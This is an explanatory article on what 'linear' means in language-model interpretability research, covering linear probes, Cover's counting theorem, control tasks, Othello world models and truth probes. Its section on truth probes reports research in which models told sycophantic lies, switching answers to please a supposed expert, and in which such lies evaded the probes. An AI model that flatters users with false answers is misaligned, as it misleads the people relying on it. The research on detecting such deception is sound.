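# Linear separability, linear decoding and affine relational maps: three senses of "linear" in language-model representations

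## What three things can "linear" mean of a hidden state?

A large language model computes how probable each possible next word of a text is. Along the way, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs, examine what information these lists hold. They often report that a model represents something "linearly", such as the sentiment of a film review or the latitude of a city. The word has at least three meanings in this literature. Linear separability means that a flat boundary divides the hidden states for one class of inputs from those for another. Linear decoding means that a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, plus a constant, gives the value of some quantity. An affine relational map multiplies the hidden state for any subject of a relation (a musician) by the same matrix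 and adds the same vector, which gives the hidden state from which the model predicts the object (an instrument).

### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each token. A vector is a list of numbers, which can also be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

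Each layer has two parts. Attention takes a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier token positions, which is how the vector at "Davis" can come to depend on the "Miles" in front of it. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in. In the account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give of the architecture, one layer's update amounts to

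hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the output of attention and mₗ the output of the MLP at layer ℓ. The vector hₗ at one token position is the hidden state for that position and layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Because each layer only adds to it, a hidden state equals the original token vector plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have contributed so far. Its length runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

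Elhage and colleagues also observed that rotating this space and adjusting the model's matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A single coordinate of a hidden state therefore need not mean anything on its own, so interpretability researchers look at weighted sums of coordinates, which correspond to directions in the space.

After the last layer the model has to turn a hidden state into a prediction. It multiplies the hidden state at the final position by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

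p(t) = exp(uₜ·h) / Σᵥ exp(uᵥ·h)

Here uₜ is the unembedding row for token t, and uₜ·h is a dot product, computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A higher score always means a higher probability. After "Miles Davis plays the", a model that has learned which instrument Davis played gives the highest score to "trumpet".

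Addition and the unembedding are linear, but the weighting inside attention, the inner function of the MLP and layer normalisation (a rescaling step omitted from the formulas above) are nonlinear. The design therefore does not guarantee that a linear formula can recover a fact about Miles Davis from a hidden state.

In linear algebra, a function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = c·f(x) for every number c. Between finite-dimensional spaces, the linear functions are exactly the multiplications by a matrix, f(x) = Wx, and they always send zero to zero. An affine function adds a constant vector: f(x) = Wx + b. The conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, F = 1.8C + 32, is affine but not linear, because doubling 10°C to 20°C raises the Fahrenheit value from 50 to only 68. In machine-learning papers, "linear" mostly covers both kinds of function. The difference matters little, because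 appending a coordinate that always equals 1 to every input turns the constant into one more column of the matrix. All three definitions below allow the constant.

### Three definitions and one trumpeter

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the example sentence "Miles Davis plays the trumpet." According to the paper, the hidden state at the last token of a name accumulates information about the person over the early layers. By about halfway through the model, the vector at "Davis", which we call h, reflects that he played the trumpet and came from Alton, Illinois. One can try to read three facts from h: whether he is a musician, when he was born, and which instrument he plays.

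The question about musicians has a yes-or-no answer, and it calls for linear separability. Suppose a researcher runs a model on the names of many people, records the hidden state at the last token of each name at one chosen layer, and labels each person as a musician or not. The two classes are linearly separable if there exist a vector w and a number b such that

w·h + b > 0 for every musician, and w·h + b < 0 for everybody else.

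The points where w·h + b is zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions in a space of d. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and for a given w, b sets its distance from the origin. Only the sign of the score matters, so a score of 0.01 for Miles Davis and 40 for the singer Cat Stevens would put them in the same class. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed linear separability in the 1960s, long before language models, when they worked out what the simple neural networks of the day could and could not compute.

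A birth year is a quantity, and here the size of the score matters. Write z for the true or intended value of a feature. Linear decoding succeeds if there exist a vector w and a number b such that

|w·h + b − z| ≤ ε

for every hidden state in the set, or on average over the set. For Miles Davis the formula should come out near 1926; with the same w and the same b, it should come out near 1948 for Cat Stevens. The tolerance ε has to be part of the claim. A formula that is off by two years and one that is off by fifty both "decode" birth years in some sense, and only the first would surprise anyone.

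Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, ran this experiment on Meta's Llama 2 13B, whose hidden states have 5,120 dimensions. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each of 1,000 well-known people's names. They then fitted a regression that compresses the 5,120 numbers into a few weighted sums and uses those to predict the year Llama 2 gives when asked, which need not be correct. With seven sums, they reached an R² of 0.91. R² compares the squared errors of the predictions with those from guessing the average year for everybody. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than the average. At 0.91, the typical error is about 30 per cent of the spread in the years. The prediction is a weighted sum of the seven weighted sums, so it reduces to a single vector w and a single constant b and fits the definition.

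The instrument is neither a class label that the researcher has picked in advance nor a number. Hernandez and colleagues treat it as the object of a relation, "plays the instrument", which links Miles Davis to the trumpet, Cat Stevens to the guitar and Carol Jantsch to the tuba. Let s be the subject's hidden state, at the last token of the name in a middle layer. Let o be the hidden state at the end of the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" after the last layer, which is the vector that the unembedding turns into a score for "trumpet". The relation has an affine relational map if one matrix W and one vector b satisfy

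W s + b ≈ o

for every subject of the relation. The pair (W, b) belongs to the relation and not to any one musician or instrument. It must carry the vector for Davis to one that yields "trumpet" and the vector for Jantsch to one that yields "tuba", while a different relation, such as the city where a person was born, needs its own pair. To decide whether the result is close enough, Hernandez and colleagues check whether the map and the full model give the highest score to the same token.

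The affine relational claim is the most specific of the three. An affine relational map has to output a whole vector that matches a target supplied by the model, whereas a separating hyperplane or a decoder outputs one number per hidden state, and the researcher chooses what that number represents. In a model the size of Llama 2 13B, w has 5,120 entries and W has about 26 million. Separability and decoding also describe only what a vector contains, while the affine claim is that, for a given relation, one matrix multiplication and one addition can replace the many layers of attention and MLPs between s and o.

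The idea goes back to Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton's linear relational embedding (2001), which represented each relation by a matrix alone; Hernandez and colleagues added the constant vector b. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) uses the name "relational linearity" for a version in which the affine map may recover only the part of the output vector that lies in some linear subspace. Such a map could recover everything about o that bears on instruments and miss the rest.

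Other authors distinguish different senses of "linear". Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, list separability, the claim that changing a concept always moves the model's vector in the same direction, and the stricter claim that it always adds the same vector. Kiho Park and colleagues (2024) distinguish three notions, which concern the directions used to measure a concept and those used to change it.

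### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of these claims are called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found two new papers on Google Scholar that used the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. A few older papers use similar words for unrelated ideas, such as one from 1976 on how people place numbers along a mental line.

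The survey traces the surge to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, which proposed that neural networks represent features as directions in the space of hidden states. A feature here is any property of the input that a model might keep track of. Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition had conflated two claims. The first is that each feature is one-dimensional, a single direction. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, so a hidden state that holds two features is the sum of their vectors, and a stronger feature has a longer vector. Olah considered the second claim deeper. If it fails, many of the field's methods need rethinking, whereas most of the work would still hold if some features had several dimensions.

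*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) distinguishes two readings of the hypothesis by how many features it covers. The weak reading is that some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions, and the strong reading is that all or nearly all of them do. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity, judged the weak reading well supported and the strong one speculative, since examples of linear features, however many, don't show what the remaining features look like. Some researchers have proposed making a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one, but Smith doubts that this is a good plan unless something like the strong reading holds.

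Lee and colleagues consider the strong reading already refuted. One of their counterexamples is a finding by Joshua Engels and colleagues that the days of the week lie on a circle in the hidden states of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak reading can't be refuted, because its defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature was not among the "some". Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, not a universal law.

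The strong and weak claims concern how many features are linear, but they don't define what makes a single feature linear. That definition has to come first, as the example of weekdays arranged in a circle shows. A straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the other six, so "Tuesday" is linearly separable from the other days. But no weighted sum of the coordinates rises steadily from 1 to 7 around the circle, so linear decoding of the day's number would fail. Two researchers could therefore report opposite results about whether the same model represents weekdays linearly, and both be right.

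Lee and colleagues propose that researchers stop asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. They ask researchers to name four things with every claim: the model, the place in the model where they read the hidden state, the feature, and the dataset. The survey has examples of how much the results depend on these choices.

- Feature: Neel Nanda and colleagues trained probes (small classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input) on a model of the board game Othello. Probes for "black" or "white" on each square reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Probes for "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99 per cent.
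- Dataset: GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75 per cent on analogies of the form "man is to woman as king is to what?", which researchers solve by adding and subtracting vectors. On a larger set of analogies it fell below 30 per cent.
- Place: the best-known theoretical results, by Park and colleagues among others, apply only to the hidden state just before the unembedding. Experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, which those results do not cover.

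"Place" includes the token as well as the layer. Heinzerling and Inui recorded the hidden state at the end of a person's name. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) also reports a good linear fit for birth years, in Llama-3.1-8B, but from the hidden state at the question mark that ends the prompt. By then the model has processed the whole question and may already be computing an answer, so the two results are evidence about different stages of the computation. A finding about one model may also not hold for a successor with different training data or architecture, and developers replace their models often.

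With those four things fixed, Lee and colleagues define a feature as linearly represented if some W and b satisfy

average over x in the dataset of loss(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where h(x) is the hidden state for input x, y(x) is the feature's value, and the loss measures how wrong the prediction is. The formula is general enough to hold all three senses of "linear", depending on what one puts in for y and for the loss. Let y be a class label, let the loss be 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, and set ε to zero: on a finite set of examples with two classes, the result is linear separability. Let y be a number and the loss the size of the error, and it is linear decoding. Let y be the hidden state from which the model predicts the object of a relation, and it is an affine relational map. Much of the confusion in the literature comes from leaving y, the loss and ε unstated.

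The formula covers only what the survey calls the formation of a representation, meaning whether the hidden state contains the information in linear form. Whether later layers use that information is a separate claim. To test it, a researcher changes the hidden state in a specified way and checks whether the output changes to match. For example, the researcher makes an edit to the vector at "Davis" that should move his birth year to 1950, then checks whether the model answers 1950.

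## What does it show when a hyperplane separates two classes?

A hyperplane that separates musicians from everyone else is informative only if most other groupings of the same people could not be separated this way. This condition often fails in language models because their representations have so many dimensions. With a few thousand names and 4,096-dimensional hidden states, a separating hyperplane exists for almost every grouping, including random ones. Separability alone is therefore weak evidence, and much of the research on probes concerns what further evidence is needed.

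### Hulls, hyperplanes and probes

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Sparsity-Probe* (Ben-Shaul and Dekel, 2021) defines two sets as linearly separable if their convex hulls do not intersect. For finite sets, this is equivalent to the definition by w and b. If w·h + b is positive at every musician's hidden state and negative at every non-musician's, it is also positive at every weighted average of the musicians' states and negative at every weighted average of the non-musicians', so the hulls cannot intersect. Conversely, if the hulls do not intersect, the hyperplane that bisects the shortest line segment between them at a right angle separates the classes.

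Even four points in a plane can be labelled so that no straight line separates the two classes. This happens when the points are the corners of a square and each class is a pair of opposite corners. The diagonals cross at the centre, so the centre lies in the convex hulls of both classes. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR).

An affine map, which multiplies hidden states by a matrix and adds a constant, can't repair such a failure. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that an affine map leaves their measure of separability unchanged if it never sends two different points to the same place. The repair requires a nonlinear step or information from other tokens. The result also implies that separability doesn't depend on how far apart the classes are. Two separable classes remain separable even when squeezed together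 along one axis until they almost touch.

The usual test is a probe, a linear classifier trained on the output of one layer of a frozen network. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, although Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces similar experiments on word vectors to 2015. Alain and Bengio trained probes on image classifiers to predict what an image showed. In ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, the probe's error on new images fell almost steadily from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block of layers. No layer can add information about the image that the pixels did not contain. Later layers discard some of that information and leave what remains about the object in a form that a linear classifier can use. A successful linear probe is therefore evidence about the form of the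 information as well as its presence.

For two classes, let yᵢ be +1 for a musician and −1 for anybody else. A logistic probe looks for the w and b that minimise

average over i of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b)))

Each term is near zero when a hidden state lies far on its correct side, and large when it lies far on the wrong one. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. But on separable data there is no minimum, as Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAPTOR*. If some w and b separate the classes, each doubling of both lowers the loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty on the length of w and tune its strength on held-out data.

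A support-vector machine chooses among the separating hyperplanes. It minimises the length of w subject to

yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i

and the solution is the hyperplane with the largest margin, meaning the largest distance to the nearest hidden state, which equals 1/‖w‖. If the classes are not separable, no w and b meet the conditions. Practical versions tolerate violations at a price C, and a very large C approximates the strict test.

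### How many groupings a hyperplane can separate

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a count of the labellings that a hyperplane can separate. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, which means that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane (in a plane, no three on a line). There are 2ᴺ ways to divide the points into two labelled classes. The number of these that a hyperplane can separate is

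2 · Σₖ₌₀ᵈ C(N − 1, k)

where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of N − 1. For three points in a plane the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is all of them. For four points it gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. If the four points form a square, the two missing labellings are the XOR pattern and the same pattern with the labels swapped. For six points it gives 32 out of 64.

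The same pattern holds in any number of dimensions. Up to N = d + 1 points, every labelling is separable, and at N = 2(d + 1) exactly half are. Dividing the formula by 2ᴺ gives the share of separable labellings. This equals the chance that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d heads, which explains why the share falls so abruptly near N = 2(d + 1). With d = 4,096, the size of the hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B, a hyperplane can separate any labelling of up to 4,097 points. It can separate about 98 per cent of labellings at 8,000 points, half at 8,194, and about 1 per cent at 8,400.

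A researcher who labels 3,000 hidden states by tossing a coin will therefore find a hyperplane that separates heads from tails. Real hidden states vary mainly along a small fraction of the available dimensions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective dimensionality of fewer than 100 for its data, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. But Cover's count requires only that the points are not exactly aligned, so tiny differences along the remaining axes are enough for a separating hyperplane to exist, though it may pass extremely close to some of the points.

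Gao and colleagues checked how often this happens in practice. They tested six two-class datasets at each of a language model's 28 layers, for 168 combinations. For each combination they trained three support-vector machines, with C set to ten thousand, a million and a hundred million, and called it separable if any of the three made no errors on the training data. By this test, 152 combinations (90 per cent) were separable. The solver often stopped before it had converged, and they treat the result as a diagnostic, not a proof. An unfinished run can miss a separating hyperplane, but it can't classify every training example correctly unless one exists, so the true number may be higher than 152. A perceptron found a separating hyperplane in 144 cases.

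The same paper reports how well penalised logistic probes did on examples that they had not seen, in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families:

| Dataset | Layers separable in training, of 28 | Accuracy on new examples at the best layer, lowest to highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cities (true or false statements) | 26 | 98.8–99.9 |
| STSA (positive or negative film reviews) | 26 | 93.2–94.8 |
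| HateXplain (hateful posts or others) | 26 | 74.1–79.0 |
| Sarcasm (sarcastic or sincere headlines) | 28 | 89.6–96.5 |
| Common (true or false general claims) | 24 | 71.6–74.6 |
| CounterFact (true or false facts) | 22 | 80.0–90.9 |

Cities, film reviews and hateful posts (HateXplain) were separable at the same number of layers. On new examples, the probe for Cities was almost always right, while the probe for HateXplain was wrong about one time in four. CounterFact was separable least often but gave better probes than HateXplain, so training separability did not predict even how the datasets ranked on probe accuracy. Accuracy on Cities stayed at about 99 per cent when Gao and colleagues put no city in both the training and the test data, so the probe had not simply memorised which cities went with "true".

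Separable training data also don't determine a unique hyperplane. Gao and colleagues removed a random fifth of their examples, refitted the probe, and repeated this twenty times. With a penalty fixed in advance, the typical cosine similarity between the resulting vectors w was 0.81, where 1 means identical directions. Tuning the penalty raised the similarity to 0.90.

### Separable and easily separable

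Margins show a difference that a yes-or-no test for separability misses. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning a set of 256 nested logical expressions, similar to "(True and False) or (True xor True)" but longer, and recorded its hidden states while it worked through the parts in writing. With 256 points in thousands of dimensions, some hyperplane will separate almost any labelling. So they measured how many randomly chosen dimensions must be kept, on average, for the cases where a given part is true to remain separable from those where it is false. A small number means that the classes are far apart relative to their size. The calculation doesn't require training a classifier, setting a penalty or splitting the data into training and test sets.

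The number dropped sharply just before the model wrote down the result of a step, rose again, and then dropped less far when the model needed that result for the next step. The accuracy of ordinary probes stayed high long after the model had computed the result, so the probes alone would suggest that the model kept it in the same condition throughout. Chun and colleagues distinguish between information that someone can merely retrieve and information whose geometry is ready for processing. They propose that the model frees up room in the hidden state for the next result. Neither measurement shows whether the model uses the separated information.

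### Control tasks and the replies to them

Testing on new examples removes the effect that Cover counted, but a probe can still succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in a newspaper text, using the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For comparison, they built a control task by giving every distinct word a random tag and keeping it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and having memorised its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

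| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes perform about equally well on the real task. However, the large nonlinear probe is nearly as accurate on random tags, so its 97.3 per cent is poor evidence that ELMo's hidden states are organised by part of speech. Linear probes are less accurate on random tags, but 71.2 per cent is still a lot for a linear formula to memorise. The probes were tested on new sentences, but most of the words in them had appeared in training, so the probes could reuse the tags they had memorised.

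Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer tagged slightly more accurately than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but they were less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to access in the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

Critics accepted the need for a baseline but objected to control tasks. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Tiago Pimentel and colleagues object that in a control task "love" is always a noun or always a verb, unlike in any real language, and that the best possible model for such a task only memorises. They also argue for using the most powerful probe available, because only that gives a good estimate of how much information a hidden state contains. They are right about how to estimate the amount of information,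 but the claim that two classes are linearly separable is about the form that information takes, and a nonlinear probe can't support it. According to Belinkov, later work found that the baseline Pimentel and colleagues proposed instead was almost equivalent to control tasks, in theory and in practice.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels isolate the probe's contribution. Its method, which prompts a language model for the tags, scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, about 20 points below its score on real tags. It was the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but another test in the 2022 paper indicated the opposite.

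Another reply is to measure how much effort a probe needs to learn the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, treats probing as data transmission. Two people have the hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. They can send a first batch uncompressed, train a probe on it, use the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, and so on. If the hidden states are organised by the label, the probe becomes accurate after a few batches and the message is short. For random tags the message stays long, even if the final accuracy is high. Message length therefore reveals memorising without a separate control task or a hand-picked probe size.

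Belinkov notes that random tags for words have no obvious counterpart when the label belongs to a whole sentence. Researchers then have to ask what else in their data a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only where a state came from. To test for this, the paper's control shuffles the labels among states from the same position. The paper scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 50 probes beat their controls, by 0.28 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position doesn't account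 for their success.

### When a probe fails because of the label

The best-known failure of a linear probe comes from the Othello model mentioned earlier. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, with 8 layers and hidden states of 512 dimensions, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3", and no board states. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of cases.

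To test whether the model represents the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares at every layer. Linear probes on an untrained network with random weights were wrong on 27 to 29 per cent, so training the network had hardly helped. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represents the board, the representation has no simple linear form.

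In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained model but relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", which produced the jump in accuracy described earlier. Linear probes for the new labels reached 90.9 per cent at the first layer tested and 99.6 per cent at the best one, above the 98.7 per cent of the best nonlinear probe for colours. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same rise, from 90.8 to 99.5 per cent, and notes that the rules of Othello don't require a player to know who is black. A move is legal if it encloses the other side's discs, whichever colour they are.

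A disc's colour is the XOR of two facts: whether it belongs to the player about to move, and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one of the opponent's, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m × t is +1. If the model stores m along one axis and t along another, the four combinations form a square whose opposite corners have the same colour, so no hyperplane can separate black discs from white ones using these two axes. For example, a hyperplane that separates discs by m alone and labels them all correctly on Black's turns will label them all incorrectly on White's turns. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which is why the probes of Li and colleagues succeeded once they had a hidden layer.

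Cover's count also shows that the new linear probe found an organisation that most labellings would lack. In 512 dimensions, only half of all labellings are still separable at 1,026 points. Nanda and colleagues trained the probe on 3.5 million games, and it was almost always right when tested on 1,000 others.

A failure shows only that no hyperplane was found for this label in these hidden states, and a closely related label may have one. Ben-Shaul and Dekel point out that the same representation can be neatly clustered under one set of labels and completely entangled under another. In Othello there were few alternative labels to try, but for a concept such as honesty, nobody has a list of the ways a large language model might divide up the cases.

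### Do truth probes carry over to new statements?

A probe may also succeed only because the label the researcher chose happens to coincide with another one in the training data. Probes for truth are the most thoroughly studied example. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and recorded the hidden states of Llama 2 models, mostly at the full stop. Their sets on number comparisons have 1,980 statements each, far fewer than the 5,120 dimensions of the 13-billion-parameter model. Separating true from false statements within one set would therefore have shown almost nothing, so they trained probes on one set and tested them on others.

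In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes often transferred very well between topics. Probes trained on number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were only detecting probable text, since true statements are usually more probable than false ones. Negation can reverse this pattern. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is "France", which makes the statement false. They trained other probes to distinguish likely from unlikely nonfactual text. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones, so the models' hidden states contain information about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

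Negation also caused the clearest failures. At one middle layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was almost at right angles to the direction separating their negations. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the hidden states represent both truth and something like "these two things belong together". The two agree for affirmative statements such as "Paris is in France", so a probe trained only on such statements may mix them. They disagree for "Paris is not in France", which is false even though Paris and France belong together. Training on statements together with their negations improved transfer, as expected under this explanation.

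Later studies tested how far this transfer extends. According to the summary in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on a single task failed on other tasks, while training on more than 40 varied datasets helped. Truth probes also worked well on statements with simple logical changes, but less well on harder question sets such as MMLU and TriviaQA. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) changed the form of true and false statements and estimated how unfamiliar they had become from their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. It concludes that the models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

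Ying and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, on Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote or collected statements of five types: true by definition, empirical, logical, ethical, and true within a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four. They then tested the probes on two kinds of lies. To produce sycophantic lies, they asked the model a science question, asked it again on behalf of a supposed expert who preferred a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched. For the second kind, they told the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as the lie. On both kinds, the factual probes were close to guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on the role-play cases scored about 0.28 on ordinary facts, far enough below 0.5 to show that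 it partly tracked factual truth with the sign reversed.

A probe trained on all the types together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues infer that a general direction for truth exists alongside more specialised ones, and that a probe trained on one type fails to find the general one. The joint probe alone is weaker evidence than transfer would be, because a sum of specialised directions that did not interfere with one another could also sort each type correctly. As some further support, Ying and colleagues removed the joint probe's direction and trained another probe, at right angles to the first, that also worked across all types. They repeated this several times.

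They could also predict where transfer would fail. The ordinary cosine between two probes' vectors explained 56 per cent of the variation in how well one probe did on the other's data. A version that gives more weight to directions in which the hidden states vary a lot explained 98 per cent. Two probes with different vectors can still sort the same statements in the same way if the vectors differ mainly along axes where the hidden states hardly vary. Part of the gap between facts and sycophancy arises late in training. In the 70-billion-parameter model, factual probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before the base model was trained to be a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards.

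*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a truth probe that fails although truth remains linearly recoverable from the hidden states. The probe was trained on examples from contexts in which the model complied with instructions about what to answer. In these contexts, the truth and the prescribed answer determine each other exactly, so no amount of such data, for training or held-out testing, can show which of them a probe has learned. The paper's remedy is to test on cases where the two disagree, and to check separately whether the hidden states have changed or only the fitted probe has.

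## What more does linear decoding of a value claim?

Linear decoding requires the score w·h + b to match a value within the tolerance ε, which constrains the hidden states much more tightly than separability does. If the score gives everyone's birth year, it must differ as much between people born in 1850 and 1860 as between people born in 1950 and 1960. A model might instead store births in the correct order but squeeze the nineteenth century into a small interval. For any given year, a hyperplane would still separate earlier births from later ones, but the years would not be linearly decodable.

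### Fitting and scoring a regression probe

Researchers usually look for w and b by least squares, which minimises

Σᵢ (zᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)²

over the training examples, where zᵢ is the value that belongs to hidden state hᵢ. High dimensionality causes the same trouble here as it does for hyperplanes. With at most d + 1 hidden states in general position, some w and b fit any list of values exactly, even random ones. With more examples, the fit to random values gets worse only gradually: the expected R² on N training examples is d/(N − 1). A probe on 4,096-dimensional hidden states with 8,193 examples would reach an R² of about 0.5 on pure noise.

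Ridge regression reduces this overfitting by adding a penalty λ‖w‖² to the sum. If the hidden states and the values all have mean zero, the solution is

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀz

where the rows of H are the hidden states, z is the list of values and I is the identity matrix. The penalty has little effect along axes where the hidden states vary a lot. Where they hardly vary, it shrinks the weight towards zero, which stops the probe from fitting noise by magnifying tiny differences. Researchers then compute R² on examples that played no part in the fit. On such held-out data R² can fall below zero, which means that predicting the average for everybody would have done better.

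Rank correlation is weaker evidence, because it compares only the order of the predictions with the order of the true values. Suppose a readout doubles each time the true value rises by 1, going from 1 to 512 as the value goes from 1 to 10. The rank correlation is 1, but the best straight-line rescaling of the readout has an R² of only 0.64. Accuracy on a question such as "born before 1900?" is weaker still, because it tests only which side of one threshold each value falls on.

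### Maps and dates in Llama 2

The best-known regression probes come from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They compiled six datasets of names with known coordinates or dates, ran each name through Meta's Llama 2 models, and recorded the hidden state at its last token. Then they fitted a ridge regression at every layer, with λ chosen by cross-validation. These are the R² values on held-out names, 60 per cent of the way through the layers:

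| Dataset and target | Names | Linear probe, 7B model | Linear probe, 70B model | Nonlinear probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide (latitude, longitude) | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
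| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before a name lowered the score. The nonlinear probe, which had one hidden layer of 256 units, scored at most 0.015 higher than the linear one in the largest model. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the representation is linear, or at least linearly decodable. The comparison is less decisive on the three datasets where the nonlinear probe did worse, because that probe could have matched the linear one, so its training evidently did not reach the best fit.

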